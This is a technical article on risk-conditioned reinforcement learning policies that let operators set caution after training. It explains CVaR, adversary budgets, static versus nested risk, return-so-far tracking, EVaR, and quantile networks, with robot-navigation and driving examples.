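# Risk-conditioned policies: setting the degree of conservatism at deployment

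## Why choose the degree of caution after training

A risk-conditioned policy is a controller with an extra input, a number that sets how cautiously it acts. Its operator can change that number after training, for a new building or a new group of users, without retraining the controller. Most controllers lack this input, so their designers have to choose the degree of caution before training and retrain to change it.

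The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on the current state, often by drawing at random from a set of weighted options. Each action brings a positive or negative reward. The *return* of an episode is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones discounted: Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Z is random because a robot running the same policy from the same spot can do well on one run and badly on the next if a pedestrian steps out or a wheel slips. Each policy therefore has a return distribution, and to rank two policies we must first turn each distribution into a single number.

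Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a policy by its mean, or expected, return. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubted that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The usual alternative is to judge a policy by its worst possible outcome, but they noted that a car whose goal is never to crash would stay in the garage. These two criteria correspond to indifference to risk and extreme aversion to it, and most applications need something in between.

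### Caution set by an adversary

One well-known way to build in caution is to train the controller against an opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots together with a second policy, the adversary, which applied forces to destabilise them, such as pushes on both feet of a two-legged walker. At every time step, both policies observe the state and act. The robot then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy for some iterations with the adversary frozen and improving the adversary with the robot frozen, until neither changes much.

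An adversary needs a limit, called the *adversary budget*. Pinto and colleagues limited the size of the adversary's force. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a number ε to bound how far the adversary may perturb the controller's actions. *LiRA* (2024), a method for robots that learn a model of their surroundings, has a maximum disturbance intensity that the designer specifies in advance. A *minimax policy* for a budget ε does as well as possible against the worst adversary within that budget. It solves max over π of min over ν of E[Z], where π is the controller's policy and ν ranges over the permitted adversaries. Only the disturbance is worst-case, and the expectation still averages over the chance events in each episode.

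The adversary's budget determines how cautious the finished controller is. With a budget of zero, the game becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues noted that as the adversary gets stronger, training concentrates on lower percentiles of the return, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can stop the robot from ever achieving its task. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, described why unregulated adversaries cause trouble well before that point. An adversary rewarded for raising the controller's cost can always get more reward by pushing harder, so huge disturbances come to dominate the learning, and performance under normal conditions often drops below that of methods with no robustness. Lee and Lee instead score the adversary on cost relative to squared disturbance, so a larger disturbance improves its score only when the cost grows proportionally faster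 than the squared disturbance. The resulting controller still has a single degree of caution that can't be adjusted after training.

### Where one setting fails

A robot moving around a building may need different degrees of caution in different places. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a risk-averse policy suits areas with pedestrians, whom the robot should not frighten, but may be too averse to go through a narrow passage. Their reward function has a penalty of 0.02 for every time step and 10 for a collision. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands still forever receives a total discounted penalty of 2, a fifth of the penalty for one immediate collision. Every attempt at a tight doorway carries some chance of a collision, so a policy that counts only its worst outcomes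 can do better by never trying, unless the rewards for progress make up the difference. *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), an account of the same project by NAVER LABS, the company behind it, gives more extreme examples, with a robot that is very cautious near small children and as efficient as possible in warehouse zones that only robots enter.

Choi and colleagues drove a real robot through a cluttered office, once in each direction with each policy. A policy trained on the mean return took 115 and 111 seconds and had five collisions. A policy trained for strong caution had no collisions, but it took 141 and 128 seconds and wavered from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle. A third policy, trained for mild caution, had no collisions and took 104 and 114 seconds. Two runs per policy is very little data, but the third result slightly weakens the argument for an adjustable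 setting, because one fixed setting was good enough on this course, provided somebody knew to pick it. The argument depends on the robot having to work in different kinds of places.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same argument about chatbots in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. In medicine or law, even a small probability of a severely harmful answer may be unacceptable. In casual conversation or creative writing, the same conservatism makes answers less helpful and less varied. They think no single level of risk aversion is likely to suit every application, or every user of one application.

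### Measuring caution with CVaR

Adjustable caution requires a parameter with a precise meaning. The usual choice is the *risk level* α in *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible return. In *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR, with the sign reversed so that losses count as positive), Acerbi and Tasche (2001) showed how to estimate it from data by sorting the observed returns and averaging the lowest fraction α.

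Suppose the robot has two policies for the narrow passage. The bold policy drives straight through and has ten equally likely returns: −50 (a crash), 20, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The cautious policy creeps through and returns 30 or 40 with equal chance. The bold policy is much better on average, with a mean of 46.5 against 35. At α = 0.2, only the worst fifth of returns counts. That fifth averages −15 for the bold policy, from the returns of −50 and 20, and 30 for the cautious one.

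| Risk level α | CVaR, bold | CVaR, cautious | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46.5 | 35.0 | bold |
| 0.7 | 34.3 | 32.9 | bold |
| 0.66 | 32.4 | 32.4 | tie |
| 0.6 | 29.2 | 31.7 | cautious |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 30.0 | cautious |
| 0.2 | −15.0 | 30.0 | cautious |
| 0.1 | −50.0 | 30.0 | cautious |

The preferred policy changes from bold to cautious as α falls below 0.66, where both policies score about 32.4. The worst 66% of the bold policy's outcomes consists of the six lowest returns, each with probability 0.1, plus 0.06 of the seventh, which gives (0.1 × 175 + 0.06 × 65) / 0.66 = 21.4 / 0.66. For the cautious policy, it consists of all the 30s and 0.16 of the 40s, which gives (0.5 × 30 + 0.16 × 40) / 0.66 = 21.4 / 0.66. The change is abrupt because there are only two policies to choose from. Lowering α from 0.6 to 0.1 changes the scores a great deal but doesn't change the decision.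 For α to change behaviour gradually, there must be a range of behaviours to select from.

Counting only a fraction of the seventh return affects the result. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the threshold that marks off the worst fraction α. Acerbi and Tasche showed that this goes wrong when individual return values have positive probability, because the average can then cover more than the fraction α. In the example, the shortcut would give 34.3 for bold and 35 for cautious at α = 0.66, and would move the change of preference to α = 0.7.

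The threshold, known as value at risk, is a poorer guide to danger than CVaR. For the bold policy at α = 0.2, raising the crash penalty from 50 to 5,000 would leave value at risk at 20, while CVaR would fall from −15 to −2,490. Majumdar and Pavone reported that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks to replace value at risk with CVaR when they assess market risk.

Some papers run the scale in the opposite direction. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) uses losses and confidence levels such as 0.95, which corresponds to α = 0.05 here. It also introduced a formula that many training methods use. Rewritten for returns, the formula gives CVaR as the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)]. For the bold policy at α = 0.2, the threshold η = 20 gives 20 − 5 × (0.1 × 70) = −15, as before. A learning algorithm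 can use this formula to adjust the threshold and the policy together by following gradients, without sorting outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that CVaR also equals the mean result against one particular kind of budget-limited adversary.

### Quantiles and distortion functions

CVaR belongs to a larger family that is easiest to describe with quantiles. For a fraction τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile of the return is the smallest value z such that the return is at most z with probability at least τ. The bold policy's quantile is −50 for every τ up to 0.1, then 20 up to 0.2, then 40 up to 0.3, and so on to 80. Drawing τ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and taking the τ-quantile gives a sample from the return distribution. The average of many such samples approaches the mean.

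A *distortion function* ψ maps each τ to another fraction ψ(τ), so the policy's score becomes the average of the ψ(τ)-quantiles. For CVaR, ψ(τ) = ατ. At α = 0.2, every ψ(τ) lies between 0 and 0.2. Half the draws of τ give a quantile of −50 and half give 20, so the average is again −15.

Besides CVaR, Choi and colleagues tested another distortion function, a power rule that at one setting is ψ(τ) = 1 − √(1 − τ). Applied to the bold policy, this rule raises the weight on the crash from 10% to 19% and lowers the weight on the best return from 10% to 1%. The bold policy then scores about 29 and the cautious one 32.5. The power-rule score depends on all ten returns, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 depends only on the worst two.

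Majumdar and Pavone give a principled reason to stay within this family. They set out six conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, for example that an option which costs at least as much as another in every circumstance must rate as at least as risky. The measures that meet all six are exactly the distortion measures, which include the mean, the worst case and CVaR. However, their argument assumes that costs are in money, and few reward functions are expressed that way. NAVER LABS conceded that a flat penalty of 10 per collision does not distinguish a light touch from a serious impact. Lowering α cannot restore that distinction, because it gives more weight to bad returns, and the reward function alone determines how bad a return is.

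### Three ways to get several degrees of caution

The simplest method is to train a separate policy, called a *fixed-level policy*, for each risk level and let the operator switch between them. The same method works for minimax policies, with one policy per adversary budget. However, NAVER LABS reported that training one navigation policy often takes hours, and for language models, Liu and colleagues cited both the repeated training and the storage of several large models as drawbacks. The operator can also choose only from the levels that were trained.

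Another method learns the return distribution once and re-weights it when choosing actions. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network for Atari games that takes τ as an input and gives the τ-quantile of the return for each available action. To act at risk level α, the program draws several values of τ (32 in the paper), multiplies each by α, averages the resulting quantiles for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Changing the level of caution only requires changing α in that multiplication. Choi and colleagues observed that the procedure has to score every possible action, so it can't be used when actions are continuous, as a robot's speed and turning rate are. The learned quantiles also describe the returns the robot would get if it kept acting as it did in training, but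 a new α changes how it acts. Dabney and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by applying each re-weighting during training as well.

The remaining method is the risk-conditioned policy described in the opening paragraph, which takes α as an input so that one network gives the action for any state and risk level. Training samples many values of α and improves the policy's CVaR at each. Choi and colleagues did this for their robot, and Liu and colleagues did it for language models. The policy handles continuous actions and needs only one stored model, and an operator can choose a risk level that was not used in training. However, because one network has to learn every degree of caution, it may do worse at a given α than a policy trained only for that level.

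## What a risk level means as an adversary budget

Chow and colleagues showed that CVaR equals the mean return against a budget-limited adversary, so α also sets how far that adversary can shift the odds against the controller. This equivalence is exact for a single random outcome, but over an episode of many steps it holds only if the controller keeps track of how the episode has gone. It does not cover some kinds of adversary.

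### Re-weighting the outcomes

Suppose an adversary can't touch the robot or change what any outcome is worth, and can only change how likely each outcome is. It picks a factor w for every outcome and multiplies that outcome's probability by w. No factor may be negative or exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The *dual form* of CVaR is the statement that the lowest mean return this adversary can reach is the CVaR at level α:

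CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of E[wZ], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The adversary's best strategy is to move probability from the best outcomes to the worst. It multiplies the worst outcome's probability by the full factor 1/α, then does the same for the next worst, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The original probabilities of these outcomes add up to α, because α × 1/α = 1. All better outcomes get probability 0. The new mean is the average over the worst fraction α, which is the definition of CVaR.

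Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula shows that no other choice of factors does more damage. For any permitted w and any threshold η,

E[wZ] = η − E[w(η − Z)] ≥ η − E[w · max(η − Z, 0)] ≥ η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)].

The first step uses E[w] = 1 and the last uses w ≤ 1/α. The re-weighted mean is therefore at least the formula's value at every threshold, including the best one, where the formula gives the CVaR.

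The bold policy from the previous section has ten equally likely returns. At α = 0.2 the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 5, so it can raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.5. The adversary puts half the probability on −50 and half on 20, which gives a mean of −15, as before.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a perturbation budget. The budget is smallest at α = 1, where every factor has to be 1 and the adversary can't change any probabilities, and it grows without limit as α approaches 0. An adversary can't always use its whole budget. The cautious policy returns 30 or 40 with equal chance, so doubling the probability of 30 makes it certain, and lowering α below 0.5 has no further effect.

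### One budget for a whole episode

In an episode, an outcome is a whole sequence of chance events. Chow and colleagues let the adversary multiply the probability of each possible next state by a factor it chooses at every step. The altered probabilities at each step must add up to 1, and the product of the factors along every possible sequence must be at most 1/α. The adversary therefore has to spread one budget over all the steps and can't make the worst happen at each of them. Chow and colleagues proved that the worst mean result under these rules equals the CVaR of the episode's total.

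With α = 0.25, the adversary can make any sequence of events in the episode at most 4 times as likely. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a doorway with probability 0.25, and the adversary doubles that to 0.5. If the pedestrian does step out, a factor of 2 is left, and the rest of the episode is like a new one at α = 0.5. The new level equals the old level times the factor the adversary applied to the event that happened. A second doubling would bring the level to 1, and events would then follow their original probabilities for the rest of the episode.

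The level can also fall. By making the pedestrian more likely, the adversary reduces the probability of a clear doorway from 0.75 to 0.5, which is two thirds of its original value. If the doorway turns out to be clear, the level falls to about 0.17 and the adversary has a factor of 6 left. The remaining level therefore rises after bad luck and falls after good luck.

If the robot passes ten such doorways, each blocked independently with probability 0.25, pedestrians block 2.5 of them on average. In the worst quarter of episodes, the average is about 4.3, and an adversary with a total factor of 4 can cause the same average. An adversary who received a new factor of 4 at every doorway could block all ten. Its factors would multiply to 4¹⁰, or about a million, over the episode, which is consistent with the natural probability of about one in a million that all ten doorways are blocked.

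### A new budget at every step

Researchers use both kinds of adversary. *Static* risk applies CVaR once, to the total return of the episode. *Dynamic*, or nested, risk applies it at every step to the reward plus the value of the next state, so the value of a state is

V(s) = max over actions of CVaR_α[r + γV(s′)].

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) developed recursions of this nested kind. They suit reinforcement learning, which mostly works by computing the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. They are also *time-consistent*, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is still best when the controller reassesses it halfway through. Static risk lacks both advantages in its plain form but, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes, it is often easier to interpret. For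 example, an operator can understand a static risk described as "the average of the worst quarter of trips", but the nested number has no such interpretation.

Chow and colleagues called nested risk very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step. The example with ten doorways supports this: at the same α, the adversary blocks all ten under nested risk and 4.3 under static risk.

A milder per-step level with the same total budget does not make up the difference. To keep the total factor at 4 over ten steps, each step may use a factor of at most the tenth root of 4, about 1.15, which corresponds to a per-step α of 0.87. At that level, the adversary raises the chance of a pedestrian from 0.25 to 0.287 at every doorway and blocks 2.9 doorways on average, far fewer than the static adversary's 4.3. The static adversary blocks more with the same total because it can use its budget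 in some episodes and not in others. A per-step level chosen to give 4.3 would be right only for this task.

### Keeping α constant during an episode

The simplest way to run a risk-conditioned policy is to set α once and input the same value at every step. If the policy then picks the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the episode, it acts at each step as if the adversary still had its full budget.

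*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what can go wrong. The controller starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In state A, it can choose a guaranteed 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In state B, it always gets 10. In this example, α = 0.7.

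| Assessed at α = 0.7 | Gamble in A | Sure 0 in A |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the whole task, before the start | −7.1 | 2.9 |
| CVaR of what remains, on arrival in A | 14.3 | 0 |

Before the start, the best plan is to take the sure 0 in A. A plan to gamble there returns −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3, so its worst 70% consists of all the −50s and all the 10s. Once the controller reaches A, state B is no longer possible, and the worst 70% of the gamble includes some of the 100s. A controller that applies α = 0.7 again in A will therefore gamble. Over the whole task, gambling scores −7.1 and taking the sure 0 scores 2.9.

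Nested risk also selects the gamble here, with a score of 11.2 against 2.9. Its adversary has a total budget of about 2 (1.43 × 1.43), but does less damage than the static adversary, whose total is 1.43. The static adversary first makes state A less likely, by a factor of 0.57, which lets it multiply the chance of −50 within A by 2.5 and make it certain. The nested adversary can't do this because every step is capped at 1.43. Nested risk is often more conservative than static risk at the same α, but it is not a reliable lower bound.

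Common distributional methods, such as the implicit quantile networks described earlier, take the action with the best CVaR. Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that this procedure can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither nested nor static CVaR. It passes back the whole return distribution from the next state, whereas the nested recursion passes back a single CVaR. It also ignores the luck the controller has already had, which static CVaR must take into account. Lim and Malik proposed fixing this with a threshold that changes during the episode. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objected that they had not proved their method converges, and that it computes the threshold from a learned return distribution, whose errors can lead it away from the best policy.

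So an operator who sets α = 0.25 and leaves it there does not get protection against a factor of 4, either per episode or per step. Lower settings may still produce more careful driving, but someone has to measure the effect of each setting because α does not specify it.

### Tracking the remaining level

Since the adversary's remaining budget changes during an episode, an obvious repair is to let α change with it. Chow and colleagues added the remaining level to the state and computed the best action for every pair of state and level, updating the level by the multiplication rule. Levels lie between 0 and 1, so a modest grid covers them. Chow and colleagues presented the method as giving the optimal policy for all risk levels at once, which would have been ideal for a controller with adjustable caution. Several later algorithms adopted the method.

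Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail however fine the grid is. Their two-state task at α = 0.7 again shows why. In state A, the gamble is better at levels above 0.6 and the sure 0 is better below. If the controller plans to gamble, the worst adversary makes A less likely by a factor of 0.57, so the level on arrival is 0.4 and the sure 0 is better. If the controller plans to take the sure 0, the adversary makes A more likely by a factor of 1.43, so the level on arrival is 1 and the gamble is better, with its mean of 40. Neither plan is the best one at the level it leads to. The recursion settles on a level of 0.6, where the two actions tie, and assigns the task a value of 5.7, although no policy achieves more than 2.9. At α = 0.5, which Hau and colleagues worked through, the recursion gives 4 and the true optimum is 0.

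The recursion gets the order of moves wrong. In the real problem, the controller commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the worst factors for that policy. In the recursion, the adversary first divides its budget between the states, and the controller picks an action after seeing the division, which it will not see in use. Godbout and Durand proved that the value the recursion gives a policy is never below that policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

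The recursion can choose bad actions as well as predict wrong values. In a second task from Hau and colleagues, with three actions and α = 0.5, it predicts a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0. Another action, with a true CVaR of 50, is the best choice at every level between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the recursion never selects it. Hau and colleagues showed that changing one reward can make the loss arbitrarily large. They also gave a new proof that the decomposition, which can fail when an algorithm uses it to choose actions, is exact for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the running level.

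Godbout and Durand also argued that no better algorithm can make the idea work. They started the same three-action task at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In all three cases the remaining level is 0.5 on arrival in the critical state, but each case needs a different action, so a deterministic policy that sees only the state and the remaining level can't be right in all three. They concluded that training one universal policy on these two inputs is structurally flawed, and that practitioners should train separate policies for the risk levels they care about.

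Their proof doesn't establish that conclusion for every risk-conditioned policy. If it did, there would be little point in building one. In their example, a policy that sees the *starting* level would get all three cases right, because 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are different inputs. In longer tasks the starting level isn't enough either, since the best action may depend on how the episode has gone so far, but the remaining level is only one way to record that.

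### Tracking the return so far

The sound alternative is to add a summary of the past to the state. This general technique is older, going back at least to 1977 according to *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk-averse control. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) applied it to CVaR, also called average value at risk, and reduced the problem to an ordinary one with an extended state.

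The reduction starts by fixing the threshold η in the threshold formula. The policy then affects the formula only through E[max(η − Z, 0)], the average amount by which the return Z falls short of η, so the controller has to minimise this shortfall. Because the shortfall is an ordinary average, standard methods can minimise it if the controller knows how much return it has already collected. An outer search then tries different values of η and keeps the one with the highest η − (1/α) × shortfall.

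*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra variable *stock*. It starts at c₀ = −η, and after each reward r it becomes (c + r)/γ. Without discounting, a robot with a target of 20 starts with a stock of −20. After a reward of 15, its stock is −5, because it still needs 5. Dividing by γ restates the remaining need in the units of the current step, since later rewards count for less.

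The bold and cautious policies for the narrow passage show how stock changes behaviour. Creeping through gives the smaller expected shortfall if the robot still needs less than about 48.6 when it reaches the passage, and driving straight through does if it needs more. Suppose two robots reach the passage with the same α and a target of 60 for the trip. One that has already earned 20 needs 40 more and creeps, while one that has earned nothing needs all 60 and risks a crash. This agrees with the budget picture, in which bad luck uses up the adversary's factor and raises the remaining level. It also resembles a gambler chasing losses, and an operator might reasonably not want it in a corridor full of people. Static CVaR protects the trip as a whole, as seen from its start, and does not require equal care at every moment.

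In this scheme, α only selects the starting target. If the passage is the whole task, the best target is 30 for α below 0.5 and 40 for α between 0.5 and 0.66. It jumps to 65 just above 0.66, where the preferred policy changes from cautious to bold. A controller trained for all starting targets can therefore serve every α as a single policy with one adjustable input. Hau and colleagues noted that their negative result does not affect methods of this type.

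Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that state and stock together are enough for a range of objectives that includes CVaR. They also built a deep-learning agent that takes the stock as an input, and showed that one trained agent could reach various chosen scores in the Atari game Pong when they changed its starting stock. An adjustable controller needs the same ability to change its behaviour on request after training, although reaching a chosen score is different from controlling a CVaR.

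Practice has been slower to follow, partly because stock has a much wider range than a risk level. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), where each step costs between 0 and 1, the accumulated cost at step t can be anything from 0 to t. The learning signal is also poor. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, every step has zero reward and the shortfall counts only at the end, so the controller gets no feedback along the way about which actions helped.

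*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by rewarding the controller at each step for the reduction in its shortfall. If the controller is 20 short and gains 15, its reward is 15. If it is then 5 short and gains 10, its reward is only 5, because gains beyond the target don't count. If it is 3 above the target and loses 10, its reward is −7. After a correction that depends only on the starting stock, these rewards lead to the same optimal policies as the original end-of-episode score. They also make the values easier to learn. Among bounded value functions, the kind a learning program normally works with, the older recursion's only solution is zero everywhere, which gives no information about what to do. The new recursion converges to the right values from any bounded starting guess.

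Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid map where every move carries a penalty of 1, entering a crater carries a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They divided the stock into 5,000 levels and trained once. Because the reward determines how any stock value changes, each observed move could update all 5,000 levels together. From that run they extracted policies for α between 0.01 and 1 and ran 10,000 episodes with each. Crater entries fell as α fell, and at low α the policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. Around α = 0.5 to 0.6, the robot switched from a corridor near the craters to a longer, safer route. In that range, the version that learned from experience was less stable than the one given the map's probabilities.

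For small problems, this makes Godbout and Durand's advice to train level by level unnecessary, because one run covered every level with guaranteed accuracy. The guarantee weakens as α falls, though, because the error bound is proportional to the spacing of the stock levels divided by α. At α = 0.01, the bound is a hundred times looser than at α = 1. The experiments also used lookup tables. A robot with cameras or laser sensors would need neural networks, which Muni and colleagues left to future work.

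### Limiting the adversary by KL divergence

Instead of capping every factor, one can limit how far the adversary's new probabilities q lie from the original probabilities p overall. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this as the sum of q × log(q/p) over all outcomes, which is zero when q equals p. The *entropic value at risk* (EVaR) is the worst mean return when the divergence is at most log(1/α). Hau and colleagues give its equivalent formula, the largest value over β > 0 of −(1/β) log(E[exp(−βZ)]/α).

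The same α allows a stronger adversary under EVaR than under CVaR. EVaR limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the factors, so one factor can be very large if the others make up for it. For the bold policy at α = 0.2, the limit is log 5, or about 1.61. The adversary can raise the probability of a crash from 0.1 to about 0.85, a factor of 8.5, while the CVaR adversary is limited to a factor of 5. The score drops to about −36.5, compared with −15 for CVaR. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because if no factor exceeds 1/α, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/α). Two controllers that both run at α = 0.2 may therefore differ greatly in caution if one uses CVaR and the other EVaR.

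Over an episode, the amounts the adversary uses add up under a KL budget, whereas they multiply under a CVaR budget. With α = 0.25, the adversary's KL budget is log 4, about 1.39. If it uses half of that on the first step, the remaining 0.69 corresponds to α = 0.5, which is the CVaR arithmetic in logarithms. However, the KL budget only limits the average over possible sequences, while the CVaR cap applies to each one. Tracking the remaining level works no better for EVaR than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues showed that a published recursion for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. They derived a correct one for evaluation, but found that it can also pick inferior actions.

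### Adversaries that no α describes

Both budgets multiply probabilities, so an event with zero probability stays at zero, as Godbout and Durand point out for the CVaR adversary. If no child ever runs into the road in the simulator, even the most cautious setting offers no protection against that event. Rare events have nearly the same problem. At α = 0.1, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises to at most 1 in 1,000. An event that happens once in 100,000 episodes will probably not appear in 10,000 training episodes, in which case the learned return distribution gives it no weight.

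Designers can broaden the adversary's options to include uncertainty about the model itself. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies CVaR and entropic risk to this uncertainty. The designer lists several candidate models with a degree of belief in each, and the adversary re-weights those beliefs. The adversary can therefore give more weight to a simulator with reckless pedestrians that the designer thinks unlikely, but it can't add a model missing from the list.

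An adversary who can shift a distance reading by up to 10 centimetres makes the controller act as if it were somewhere else, so it may do things it would never do in its true position. The CVaR adversary changes only how often each situation arises, not how the controller responds to it. A 10-centimetre bound on sensor error therefore can't be converted into a ratio of probabilities unless training already included errors of that size.

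Re-weighting can imitate only some adversaries that apply forces, the kind Pinto and colleagues trained against. If training included random pushes of up to 5 newtons, re-weighting can make the worst of them more frequent, but it can't produce a push of 10 newtons. Even within the trained range, imitating a persistent adversary can require a very small α. Suppose each push goes left or right with equal chance. An adversary who always pushes in the worse direction doubles the probability of that push at every step. Over ten steps this multiplies to a factor of 1,024, which requires an α of about 0.001. Over a hundred steps, the required α is about 10⁻³⁰. An adversary with a limit on the size of each push but not on the number of pushes resembles nested risk far more than static risk.

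The CVaR adversary is in one respect stronger than a designer may intend. Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, which adds randomness to the return distribution, so the adversary can re-weight the policy's random choices as well as random events in the environment. Godbout and Durand restricted their analysis to deterministic policies to keep the two apart. For a policy that acts at random, a low α guards partly against pedestrians and partly against the policy's own unlucky choices, and the score alone does not separate them.

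## Re-weighting a learned return distribution when acting

The least compute-intensive way to make caution adjustable is to train one *implicit quantile network* (IQN), Dabney and colleagues' design from the first section, and use α only when choosing an action. The method works well near α = 1 but can fail badly at low α, partly because the network estimates returns for a less cautious policy than the one the robot follows.

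### How the network learns quantiles

An IQN learns from single recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each step, the training program draws two random fractions, τ and τ′, and computes the error

δ = r + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

Z_τ(s, a) is the network's current estimate of the τ-quantile. The other two terms are the reward just received and a random quantile of the return from the next state if the robot takes action a′ there. Their sum is one sample of the return. In risk-neutral training, a′ is the action with the highest mean return.

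Minimising the *quantile loss* trains the network to predict the τ-quantile, whereas minimising the square of this error would train it to predict the mean. The quantile loss multiplies the size of the error by τ if the estimate was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. For τ = 0.15, an overestimate is therefore penalised almost six times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Suppose the true returns are those of the bold policy from the first section: −50, 20, 40 and seven higher values, all equally likely. If the estimate lies between −50 and 20, raising it by 1 adds 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 to the average loss and removes 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so training pushes it up. Between 20 and 40, the same step adds 0.17 and removes 0.12, so training pushes it down. The estimate therefore settles at 20, the 0.15-quantile.

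Dabney and colleagues also square very small errors, which makes learning smoother, and average the loss over several draws of τ and τ′. Eight draws of each gave most of the long-term benefit. The lowest quantiles remain the hardest to learn. At τ = 0.05, an outcome above the estimate gets a weight of 0.05 and one below it gets 0.95, so the estimate depends mostly on rare bad outcomes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a method relying on these quantiles makes little use of most of its data.

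### Choosing among a few actions or many

In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023) used an IQN to steer a simulated boat by choosing among nine combinations of three accelerations and three turning rates. At α = 0.25, the controller draws its 32 quantile fractions between 0 and 0.25 instead of between 0 and 1, which adds no computation. A decision took 0.28 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, regardless of α.

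When actions are continuous, the controller cannot score every one, so it has to search. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this for robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. At each step, the program scores 64 random candidate movements, draws 64 more from around the best ones and takes the highest-scoring one. This is feasible for an arm that moves in a few slow steps, but it multiplies the computation per decision and may miss the best action. The usual way to avoid the search is to train a second network that outputs the action directly. However, that network learns the best action for one scoring rule, so re-weighting the quantiles afterwards does not change the action it outputs.

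In 210 real grasp attempts per policy, the arms succeeded 82% of the time with the risk-neutral policy, 85% with α = 0.4, and 88% with another risk-averse re-weighting. But the risk-averse arms often kept looking for a better position over cardboard cup sleeves, which are hard to grip, and never attempted a grasp. In simulation, training at α = 0.25 was unstable because the arm could avoid every penalty by ending the attempt immediately, although its final success rate was still 93%. Each policy used one fixed re-weighting, so these results don't show whether one network can serve several levels of caution.

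### Adjustable caution at an intersection

In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) tested one network at several levels of conservatism. Their simulated car had to cross or merge at intersections where parked obstacles hid some of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds the network chose one of three values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A separate safety layer checked each choice against worst-case assumptions, for example that a hidden car was approaching at top speed. If the choice would leave the car unable either to stop in time or to clear the intersection, the layer substituted an emergency manoeuvre. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the other side and a penalty of 1 for triggering the safety layer.

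As expected, the car crossed faster and triggered more emergency manoeuvres as α rose. The table gives results for accurate and noisy sensors, with mostly uncooperative drivers in both cases. Interference is the sum of squared emergency jerk per episode. The standard network is a DQN, which learns only the mean return of each action.

| Controller | Accurate sensors: time (s) | Interference | Noisy sensors: time (s) | Interference |
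|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 43.1 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 25.5 |
| Standard network | 20.0 | 10.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 7.7 | 83.6 | 7.8 | 92.3 |

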